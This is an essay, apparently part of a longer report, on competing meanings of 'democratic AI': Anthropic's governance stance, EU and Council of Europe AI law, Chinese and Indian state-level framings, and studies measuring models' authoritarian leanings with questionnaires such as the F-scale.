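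CBS asked Amodei that month whether he would give his technology to the government. He said he feared a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, and he would prefer "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments. He was unsure about handing anything over, and expected such an arrangement to take years. His reluctance to trust one government had a concrete basis, because in June the Trump administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

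### The quarrel of November 2026

On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and thought that in some circumstances it should. Executives at other companies objected. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted this. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* quotes him as saying that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He argued that the case against autocrats applies equally to government by AI, however well the AI might govern. He distinguished this from automating a task, such as driving a car or designing a medicine.

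The distinction is clear for cars and less clear for offices. The Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud automated a task, but it also exercised state power over people who had no say in it. Amodei's own 2024 essay has examples near the line. He imagined AI working alongside judges to make legal decisions more impartial, though he did not propose replacing the judges. If a judge lacks the time to check the machine's work and so agrees with it in 99 cases out of 100, she still signs the judgments, but it is hard to say that she made them. Whether a use of AI counts as governing therefore depends on how much the people in charge can and do overrule it.

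The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, thinks the whole exchange missed an earlier question. AI companies are trying to build machines that can replace human labour, which no public voted for, and he thinks a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build them at all. Instead, he says, companies ask people how they would adjust the product and then do as they please with the answers. He believes the public would vote against the project if it had the chance.

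No country appears to have held such a vote, so that last claim is a guess. A fair reply to the demand for a vote is that nobody voted to invent the telephone or the internet, and liberal democracies generally let people build what the law does not forbid. Legislatures could have forbidden frontier AI and have not, and the American government has promoted it. But the reply is weaker coming from Amodei, because he says powerful AI might be the most serious threat to national security in a century, and democracies require companies to get permission before they build nuclear reactors.

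*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Amodei argues that authoritarian states would build the technology first and the world would lose great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He proposes legislation that would require audits, impose speed limits on AI that improves itself and let the whole field slow down. These arguments concern what the public should decide, and voters might find them convincing, but they do not explain why a company should have made the decision for them.

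His own views on China also weaken the first reason. If China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, then strict controls on chips would give democracies some time to ask their citizens. Amodei seems to accept part of this when he says that pacing would make room for deliberation. Yet in February he said he would not let representative governments contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that guides how Anthropic's models behave, today because legislatures are so slow. Lovely compares this with Amodei's forecasts. Joint oversight by elected governments would take years, and powerful AI could arrive in 2027. On that schedule the companies would make the largest decisions before the governments had any shared way to overrule them, unless the slowdown Amodei wants comes first.

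## Europe's trustworthy and human-centric AI

The European Union already had a law under which public authorities can fine an AI developer or take its model off the European market while the heads of American companies were arguing over who should be able to slow frontier AI. The EU seldom calls AI "democratic", preferring "trustworthy" and "human-centric". The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses these terms in *AI Excellence* to mean roughly that AI should work for people, respect the EU's values and be something people can trust. The Commission's case for treating such AI as democratic is that elected lawmakers set the rules and that the rules protect democracy. Since 2025 it has also pressed for AI that Europeans build and own, which is a different idea.

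### The seven requirements of 2019

The vocabulary comes from a group of experts whom the Commission appointed in 2018. In the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. "Lawful" helps democracy only as far as the laws do, since a dictatorship's surveillance system can be perfectly lawful. The democratic content is mostly in "ethical". The group counted respect for democracy and the rule of law among the foundations of ethical AI, and wrote that AI must not undermine democratic processes or voting. It then set seven requirements for those who build and use AI:

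| Requirement | What it asks for | How it relates to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can understand, challenge and override the system | Decisions stay with officials whom voters can hold to account |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system resists attack and works reliably | Very little, because a secure system can serve any ruler |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and control access to it | People can hold unpopular political views without being profiled |
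| Transparency | Others can trace and explain decisions, and users know they face a machine | Courts, journalists and parliaments can check how officials use AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias and consult the people affected | Equal rights, and a modest form of democratic input |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Developers consider effects on society and nature | The only requirement with a passage on democracy itself, which urges care in elections and political decisions |
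| Accountability | Auditors can examine the system, and people can seek redress | People can contest a decision, much as they can in court |

Most of these are about how organisations use a system, as was the American security commission's "democratic model" of use in 2021. They have little to do with who made the system or how a chatbot answers political questions. Only the fifth calls for developers to consult anybody, and nothing obliges them to act on what they hear. The group received more than 500 comments on its first draft and decided alone how to use them. A company could ignore the finished guidelines without penalty.

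### Democracy in the AI Act

Regulators around the world have mostly issued guidelines of this kind, whereas the EU chose binding rules, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. According to the Council of the EU's text, its first aim is to improve the internal market. It should also promote human-centric and trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The EU passed the Act mainly under its power to harmonise market rules, which helps explain why a law meant to protect democracy treats AI largely as a product. Suppliers that sell in the EU must comply wherever they are based, according to the workplace safety agency EU-OSHA (2024).

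The European Commission's *AI Act* sorts AI by risk and bans nine practices outright. Several of the bans limit what a state can do to its citizens. For example, governments may not score people on their social behaviour, and police may not, with some exceptions, use live facial recognition to identify people in public places. These bans reflect liberal values, but they apply to the users of AI rather than to a model's answers. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, whereas President Biden's 2024 memorandum applied its list of democratic values specifically to national security.

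The rules on elections are in the next category, "high-risk". They cover AI intended to influence the result of a vote or how people vote. The reason, according to the text in the European Commission's *Recital 62*, is the danger of outside interference with the right to vote and of harm to democracy and the rule of law. High-risk AI is still allowed. A party may use a chatbot to win over voters, but the chatbot's developer has to assess the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

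The category includes only systems that are intended to have this influence and whose output reaches voters directly, so it excludes software that plans a campaign's staffing. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network based in Brussels, at first found that the AI Act gave elections little protection. According to EPD's *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), most deepfakes and chatbots were in the limited-risk category, which mainly requires makers to disclose the use of AI. The Commission has since drafted guidelines on what counts as high-risk, and EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) finds them much broader than expected. They cover AI that targets political advertisements, chatbots that argue for a candidate, and applications that match a voter's opinions to a party. An attempt to influence voters counts whether or not it works, and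 whether a party or an outside agency makes it.

General chatbots are the difficult case. The draft excludes them if they have enough safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts like how to register. Without such safeguards, a chatbot can count as a voter advice tool. EPD welcomes this rule but complains that it is buried in the text, and wants the Commission to state which safeguards are sufficient. Even so, an assistant that declines to recommend a party but describes one party's record slightly more favorably than another's would probably stay outside the category if nobody intended the bias. It might reach far more voters than any campaign's chatbot. The draft also excludes AI that counts ballots, since it doesn't address voters, although a fault in it could harm an election more than an advertisement could.

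### Enforcement and delay

Each member state names authorities to supervise high-risk systems. For AI used in elections, the Act requires the state to choose its data protection authority or a body with similar independence, which is sensible because the governing parties are usually competing in those elections. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments expanded its role in enforcement. A company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, and one that violates a ban can be fined up to 7%.

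Much of this has yet to take effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the Parliament and the Council adopted the change in 2026. It came into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The reasons in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are that technical standards were late, that member states were slow to set up their authorities, and that compliance had turned out to be a heavier burden than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, gives the present timetable:

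- 2 February 2025: the first bans apply.
- 2 August 2025: the rules for general-purpose models apply, at first without fines.
- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules apply, and enforcement starts.
- 2 December 2026: a new ban applies to AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or of children.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for most high-risk uses apply, including those on elections.
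- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply.

So the election rules will not yet apply when France elects a president in spring 2027, though they would have under the original timetable. The amending law also restates the Act's aims without mentioning democracy, probably as shorthand, since the original wording still stands.

Critics of the delay want opposite things. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. But several civil society groups have urged European leaders to fully enforce the rules on frontier models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, which the EU should be able to check.

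### The Council of Europe's convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention names democracy as a subject more explicitly than the AI Act does. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind. Countries outside Europe may join.

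Article 5, on democratic processes, requires states to take measures that seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. States must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. These duties are broader than the election rules in the AI Act. They could cover a government that floods public debate with machine-written comments between elections. But a state only has to "seek to ensure" the result, and it chooses the means.

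The convention also has two large exceptions. The first is for private companies. The convention applies in full to public authorities and companies acting for them, but for other companies each state may either apply its obligations or take "other appropriate measures", which could be much weaker. The second is for security. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as they respect international law and democratic institutions, and national defence is excluded entirely. An intelligence service that used AI to watch opposition politicians would break the spirit of Article 5, but it would very likely call the work national security, and the victims would struggle to prove otherwise.

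Unlike the New Delhi Declaration from India's February 2026 AI summit, the convention will bind the states that ratify it, but few have. The first signatories in September 2024 included the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU (Eunews, 2024). Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Ukraine signed that May and declared that it would take the "other appropriate measures" for private companies (Dutch Treaty Database). The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

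That summer a Council of Europe leaflet listed 21 signatories, including every G7 member, and one ratification. The convention enters into force a little over three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe member states (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

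### Elected lawmakers and foreign models

The AI Act is an indirect form of democratic input. Voters elect the European Parliament directly, and the ministers in the Council answer to national parliaments. A company cannot veto the result, so the Act is better democratic input than any consultation a lab has run for itself. It also fits Himmelreich's view that elected bodies should settle the broad questions and leave the details to experts.

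Phrases in the Act such as "appropriate human oversight", however, will get much of their practical meaning from the EU's harmonised standards, which no parliament votes on line by line. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the next one, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. It is hard to call the standards democratic if outsiders can't see how they were written. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who acts as watchdog over the EU's administration, asks the Commission to make this work more transparent.

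The other difficulty is that the models Europeans govern are mostly developed elsewhere. The European Parliament's researchers give OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples of what the Act covers, and two of these three developers are American. European lawmakers can regulate the American developers only through their access to the European market. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU, and what they had changed since. European voters can therefore hold American labs to account in a way that someone in Nairobi cannot, though for now this mostly means that the Commission can ask the labs questions.

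A foreign company can also decline to sell. Apple has kept its AI version of Siri out of the EU. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, called this Apple's own decision and said that nothing in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, blocked the release. Whether or not she is right, the law could not make Apple release the product. Democratic control over foreign AI can therefore reduce access to it, which is the same conflict between governance and use that Seger and colleagues described. Labs may also apply European rules worldwide because one version is cheaper to run, and then people in Nairobi live under rules made by a parliament they did not elect.

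### The American objection

American officials say that European technology rules restrict speech. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's rules on taking down content and policing misinformation, and said that the United States would not let others turn American AI into a tool of censorship. He was referring mainly to the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The Commission replies that the act does not require platforms to remove lawful content, and that national parliaments or EU legislators decide what is unlawful.

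This is a fair answer about formal censorship, but it is weaker on excessive caution, because a company that risks a large fine may remove lawful material to be safe. When the EU introduced strict rules on political advertising, Google and Meta called them unworkable and stopped carrying political advertisements there in 2025. The high-risk guidelines could have a similar effect on AI. The easiest way for a chatbot to stay outside the election rules is to refuse voting advice, and a nervous developer might have it refuse most questions about parties. Because of a law meant to protect democracy, that chatbot would then look worse than one that answered when tested on whether it discusses politics freely.

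The EU acknowledges that its rules can limit speech. In the 2026 amendments, lawmakers call the new ban on sexual images a justified interference with freedom of expression because it protects the rights of others, applies only to realistic images of identifiable people, and exempts images made with consent. European lawmakers may generally restrict a right if the restriction is proportionate and has a legitimate aim, whereas American courts allow far fewer restrictions on political speech. The dispute is therefore partly between two democratic traditions, and a model could meet the standards of one but not the other. Washington's position also has difficulties, since the government makes political neutrality, as judged by its own officials, a condition of federal contracts.

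### From European rules to European ownership

The European Commission began to put more weight on where AI is made in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which promised to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In October 2025, when only 13.5% of EU businesses were using AI, its *Apply AI Strategy* asked companies and public bodies to adopt an "AI first policy" and to build on European solutions where they could. The Commission set aside about €1 billion and planned to support "sovereign frontier models" for defence and space. It still cited trustworthy, human-centric AI, but its main arguments were about competitiveness and independence.

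The Technological Sovereignty Package of June 2026 contained proposals for two laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, and a strategy for open-source software. According to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, Europe relies on outsiders for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Virkkunen wanted to avoid dependence on single dominant suppliers, "especially from non-like-minded countries". The cloud and AI law would rate services for the public sector on four levels of sovereignty, based on criteria including where the machines are, who controls the software supply chain and how secure the service is. Parliament and Council still had to negotiate both laws when EUbusiness (2026) described the package.

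Neither commissioner mentioned democracy. Their closest term was "like-minded", which they didn't define and which could mean a democracy or just a reliable ally. European ownership doesn't guarantee that a system comes from a democracy either, since V-Dem concluded in 2020 that Hungary, an EU member, was no longer one. The criteria Virkkunen named don't cover a model's answers, so a European cloud service could presumably score well on them while running a Chinese open-weights model that avoids questions about Tiananmen Square.

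So Europe still bases its claim to democratic AI on its rules, and it defends ownership mostly on other grounds. The commissioners left out a good democratic argument for ownership. A regulator's strongest threat is to take a model off the market, but if hospitals and ministries depend on that model, doing so would hurt Europeans first. The threat would be more believable if Europe had alternatives, either European models or open ones that public bodies can run themselves. Open models would help even if their developers were foreign, which is a reason to put more weight on the open-source strategy than on the supplier's nationality.

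Ownership could also weaken the rules, because a government that has spent billions on a European developer has a reason to regulate it leniently. The delays of 2026 show that lawmakers are already willing to give way when European companies complain about the burden. Virkkunen told Axios that the EU wanted to compete without loosening its regulations. The election rules, now due in December 2027, will be an early test of whether it can.

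## Democracy among states in Chinese and Indian texts

Chinese officials regard equality among governments as a form of democracy. Kenya, which had no vote on the European AI Act, became a founding member in July 2026 of an AI organisation that China set up in Shanghai and presents as an answer to developing countries' demands. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, India used "democratic" to mean getting computing power and other resources to countries that lack them. Neither meaning covers whether citizens have any say in AI or how a model answers their political questions.

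### Equal states and unequal people

The Chinese Communist Party called for the "democratization of international relations" in its 2002 congress report, under Jiang Zemin, and officials have used the phrase ever since. The thinking behind it is older. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper from China's State Council Information Office in June 2026, connects present policy with the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence of the 1950s, which include respect for sovereignty and non-interference in other countries' affairs. The English version uses the phrase "greater democracy in international relations".

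According to the white paper, all countries, whatever their size or strength, are equal members of the international community and may take part in governing it and benefit from the results. In this sense, the opposite of democracy is hegemony, in which a few rich countries make the rules for everyone else. A country with free elections can therefore still behave undemocratically abroad.

The UN General Assembly applies this equality by giving each state one vote. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 people and China has 1.4 billion, so each Tuvaluan's share of a vote is about 140,000 times as large as each Chinese citizen's. If the Assembly allocated votes by population instead, China and India together would have more than a third of them, and Tuvalu would have almost none. No voting rule can treat both states and people as equals while countries differ so much in size.

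Small countries have a good reason to prefer one vote per country, because otherwise a few populous countries could outvote them on everything. Federations often make the same choice, as the United States does in giving Wyoming and California two senators each. But Wyoming's voters choose their senators, whereas a UN delegate takes instructions from a government that its people may be unable to remove. Counting by population would not solve this, because a dictator who ruled more people would get more votes.

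China's support for equal votes is not simple self-interest, since it would gain from counting by population. But it doesn't apply the principle everywhere. In the white paper, the Chinese government complains of a "democratic deficit" in global finance and calls for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to reallocate votes to better reflect the world economy. Votes there depend mostly on economic weight, so China would be among the countries that gain most, while Tuvalu would gain next to nothing. In the UN Security Council, China supports more representation for developing countries, with priority for Africa, which would leave its own veto in place.

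### What China asks for in AI

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China asks that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that anyone supplying AI to other countries respect their sovereignty and obey their laws. China also opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. It wants developing countries to have a larger voice in decisions about AI, and it wants talks at the UN about an international body to govern AI.

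A company that followed the demand to obey local law would have to adapt its chatbot to the censorship rules of each country where it sold the product. Equality among states would then work against democratic values in how the chatbot behaves, because each government could decide what its citizens may ask. American companies face the same pressure when they localise their products, but the Chinese initiative makes compliance a principle.

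The next document was more practical. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the text, in which China calls AI an "international public good" and proposes cooperation on computing infrastructure, open-source software, data, technical standards, safety and training for developing countries. The plan invites companies, researchers and civil groups to contribute, but governments would make the agreements, with the UN as the main forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international AI organisation at the same conference in Shanghai.

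The June 2026 white paper lists AI, cyberspace and outer space among the fields where China sees gaps in the world's rules. It calls for AI governance based on openness, shared results and equal rights, and for weapons to stay under human control. It also includes democracy and freedom among the "common values of humanity". A month later, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the Shanghai conference that humanity's common values must shape the values of AI. Together, the two texts seem to call for AI that supports democracy and freedom. But Xi also said that AI must not undermine the uniqueness of different countries' cultures, and a government could easily use that uniqueness to justify a chatbot that avoids discussing free elections.

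Xi's speech calls on countries to build a "just and equitable" system by consensus, with an important role for the UN, but does not use the words "democracy" or "democratic". If consensus means that every government must agree, any of them can block a rule, so the rules would probably be broad and weak. Xi also called on countries to oppose the overstretching of national security in AI, an apparent reference to American controls on chips. Yet in DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes media reports that Beijing may restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. She is unsure whether the motive is worry about dangerous models or about leaking know-how.

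Like China, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants wider participation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him telling the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. He also counts participation by nation, as expected of the head of an organisation of states.

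### Who would decide in Shanghai

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke. According to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it is an independent organisation of governments that aims to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members.

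WAICO's membership fits the principle that a country's political system doesn't matter. The August list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) includes countries with competitive elections, such as Brazil and South Africa, and one-party states such as Cuba, Laos and Vietnam. It includes no G7 or European Union members, and India is also absent. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese technical standards, reports that a Council makes decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and any state may join.

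China's influence will depend heavily on how the Council votes, and in August the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. If each member has one vote, China will have one of 38, although it has more than a third of the members' combined population. If the Council works by consensus, any member, including one as small as Lesotho, can block a decision. Votes in proportion to funding would probably favour China, the host.

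Equal votes might not produce equal influence. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether the organisation will bring real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the organisation as a way of pushing developing countries onto Chinese AI. Zambia's delegate could vote for a safety standard that Chinese models fail, but, as in Europe, this would be harder if the country's hospitals already depended on those models. Schaefer also thinks the offer is attractive to governments that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules from institutions they did not build. A seat in Shanghai may well give these governments more say than they have elsewhere.

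The emphasis on states also excludes Taiwan, a liberal democracy of 23 million people. Beijing does not regard Taiwan as a state, so in practice an organisation open to every state is closed to it. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, finds it hard to imagine that Beijing's respect for other cultures would extend to Taiwan's effort to reduce its dependence on Chinese data and models by building its own language model.

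### Core socialist values

China also requires providers and users of generative AI to uphold the "core socialist values", which include democracy. The requirement is in rules that took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. The twelve values, which the Communist Party set out in 2012, are prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The same article of the rules forbids content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

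A 2024 technical standard made this measurable. Developers had to test a model on a sample of questions it should refuse and confirm that it refused at least 95% of them. They also had to test it on questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. A model that refused every question about politics would therefore fail, so a model has to discuss the system in an acceptable way.

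Officially, "democracy" on the list means people's democracy, in which the people are masters of the country. Chinese leaders call the present form "whole-process people's democracy", meaning that the public takes part in elections, consultation, decisions, management and oversight. They say a democracy is a poor one if its citizens matter only on election day. In *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告*, the yearly report on the work of the legislature's Standing Committee, Zhao (2026) described this democracy, the leadership of the Communist Party and the rule of law as parts of a single whole.

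Critics object that people cannot be masters of a government they cannot remove. Chinese citizens vote directly only for local congresses, which elect the higher ones level by level, and no rival party may compete for power. For these reasons, V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy. The AI rules add to the problem, because the regulator could treat a chatbot's argument for multiparty elections in China as inciting subversion. A chatbot may praise democracy in the official sense but can't safely explain why others reject that sense.

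Consultation in China sometimes changes policy, as it did with the AI rules. The regulator published a draft in April 2023 and invited comments. The final version replaced a requirement that generated content be true and accurate with a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research that did not offer services to the public. Outsiders could evidently influence how much the rules demanded of developers, but the political limits, such as the requirement about core socialist values, stayed.

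The American government demands politically neutral models only in federal contracts, so a company without such contracts can train its chatbot to attack the president. In China the requirement applies to every service offered to the public. It does not necessarily apply to models that Chinese companies offer only abroad, but a company may train one model for both markets, and testing is needed to find out how such models actually respond.

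The domestic idea helps explain the international one. If the Party represents the Chinese people, and other governments represent theirs, then equality among governments is equality among peoples, and individuals need no separate vote. Someone who doubts that an unelected government represents its people will doubt the international claim for the same reason.

### What Chinese diplomats talk about at the UN

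*Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) examines how China presents AI to other governments, using 794 Chinese-language speeches that its diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. The researchers, at the University of Lodz in Poland, took the speeches from the website of China's mission. They sorted passages into seven themes: development, society, economy, governance, AI, security, and hegemony and the West. They then counted how often each theme appeared and which ones occurred together.

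AI accounted for 322 of about 8,450 passages (just under 4%), and development for about a third. Where AI appeared with another theme, that theme was development in 40% of cases, governance in 29%, security in 13%, and hegemony and the West in fewer than 2%. Including mentions of the United States raised the last count only from seven to eight. So Chinese diplomats mostly present AI to other countries as help with development, and seldom as a contest with the United States.

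The texts do criticise the West in places. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote a 2024 speech by China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, who objected that countries using their own values as the only standard of judgement would create artificial divisions. In effect he was rejecting AI built on "democratic principles", as OpenAI uses the phrase. He wanted a mechanism within the UN in which every country takes part.

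Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also found that the speeches do not mention algorithmic control or China's own use of AI for surveillance, and barely mention how the principles would be enforced. They conclude that words such as "fairness" and "inclusiveness" are deliberately vague, to attract a broad coalition without tying China to legal standards. They add that the UN, with its equal votes and many developing countries, is a favourable place for China to seek support.

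The evidence for the omissions is stronger than the evidence for the motive. Diplomats of most countries avoid mentioning their own government's surveillance when they speak at the UN, and without speeches from other countries for comparison, one can't tell whether China is unusual. Vague language also suits any text that many governments must approve. The study has smaller weaknesses too. It gives the number of passages on hegemony and the West as 196 in one place and 232 in another. Its seven themes don't include democracy or human rights, so the counts can't show how often Chinese diplomats ask for democracy among states when they discuss AI.

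### India's charter and the question of commitment

India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India calls itself the world's largest democracy. Its elections are competitive, and the governing party lost its outright majority in 2024, but V-Dem rates the country an electoral autocracy. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's New Delhi Declaration. The Declaration refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to the basic resources of AI, supporting innovation that suits local needs and making countries' AI industries more resilient.

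"Democratic" here means wide distribution, mainly among countries. China makes a similar demand for access but describes it in other terms, such as closing the "AI divide", and reserves "democracy" for the equal voice of states. A country might have either access or an equal voice without the other, for example an equal vote in Shanghai but no data centre, or plenty of cheap computing power but no part in writing the rules.

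India's meaning is easier for rival governments to accept because it implies nothing about how they rule or how much power they hold in international bodies. This probably helps explain why the United States and China could both endorse the same text. The Charter is also voluntary, so a country with thousands of advanced chips can support it without selling, lending or donating any, and the United States can keep restricting exports. Its value will depend on what governments and companies choose to do under it.

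The Chinese texts vary more in whether they bind states. The 2023 initiative, the 2025 plan and the white paper are policy statements, and other countries cannot hold China to them. The agreement on the new organisation is a treaty, so it can bind the states that ratify it. But the organisation's work, as SESEC describes it, consists of training, matching AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and supporting the UN. None of this obliges a member to share its models or let others inspect how it uses AI at home.

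Xi made the most definite promises, on China's behalf, in July. Over five years China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes, set up cooperation centres with six regional groups, and enable 30 countries to use its AI system for weather warnings. It will be possible to check these promises in 2031. They are modest, since 5,000 places are about 1,000 a year, or seven or eight annually for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN.

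## Tests of the political values of models

When OpenAI contrasts American AI "built on democratic principles" with Chinese AI, it is partly predicting how the two kinds of model behave. Researchers can check this prediction by putting the same political questions to models from different countries, as several groups have done since 2024. In three of the tests below, an American model gave the least authoritarian answers, but in two of those, another American model gave the most authoritarian ones. The language of the question and the instructions given to a model often affected its answers more than its country of origin did.

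### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic published it to inform the public and uses it in training to shape the models. It asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes this passage and calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind that a company has published.

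Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by asking whether somebody gained power by a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can still check that power, and whether whoever holds it acts openly. The same questions apply to an American agency and a foreign government, and either could pass or fail.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) introduces OpenAI's framework for model behaviour with an argument for "democratized access", meaning AI that more people can use, understand and help shape. In October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec and named human agency as one of five values, along with faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, so a model should normally follow people's instructions within limits that OpenAI sets. Human agency is narrower than democracy, since an assistant can leave a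 user free to make up her own mind in a country where she cannot vote.

Both companies are making promises about conduct, whereas most researchers have started by testing opinions.

### From an answer to a score

The oldest questionnaire used in these tests is the F-scale (F for fascism), which Theodor Adorno and three colleagues published in 1950 to find people open to authoritarian politics. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues gave the scale's 30 statements to eight models in English and Mandarin. The models answered each statement on a six-point scale from "disagree strongly" (1 point) to "agree strongly" (6 points).

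One of the statements is "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered it three times in each language. Its average in English was 1.33, so it must have strongly disagreed twice and mostly disagreed once. Its average in Mandarin was 3.00, which is close to neutral. Llama's overall score, the average of its 30 statement averages, was 2.79 in English and 3.86 in Mandarin. The statement about insults accounts for only about 0.06 of that 1.07-point difference, so Llama must have agreed more in Mandarin with many of the other statements too.

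A score of 3.5 is the midpoint, and the people tested around 1950 averaged about 3.84. By this measure most of the models are less authoritarian than those people were:

| Model | Developer's country | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 1.89 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 2.03 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2.37 | 2.83 |
| Grok 3 Beta | United States | 2.73 | 2.88 |
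| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 2.79 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 2.59 | 3.01 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 2.65 | 2.90 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 2.04 | 2.98 |

It is less clear what the score measures. Some F-scale statements are about strong leaders, but others are about superstition, children's obedience or the sex lives of the ancient Greeks, so a strict parent who always votes might score quite high. After 1981, psychologists largely replaced the F-scale with a measure of three narrower attitudes: support for harming people when the authorities approve (aggression), willingness to obey those authorities (submission), and attachment to traditional norms (conventionalism).

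Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, used this later theory to ask whether questionnaires predict what a model does in ordinary use. They tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States in four ways:

- Closed questions: the model marks its agreement with statements from 15 published questionnaires, including the F-scale.
- Open questions: the model discusses the same statements in its own words, and three other models judge whether it agreed.
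- Scenarios: the model chooses among five actions in each of 120 described situations.
- Realistic tasks: the model carries out 1,000 requests, such as writing a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics, and a judge model decides whether the text endorses authoritarian views.

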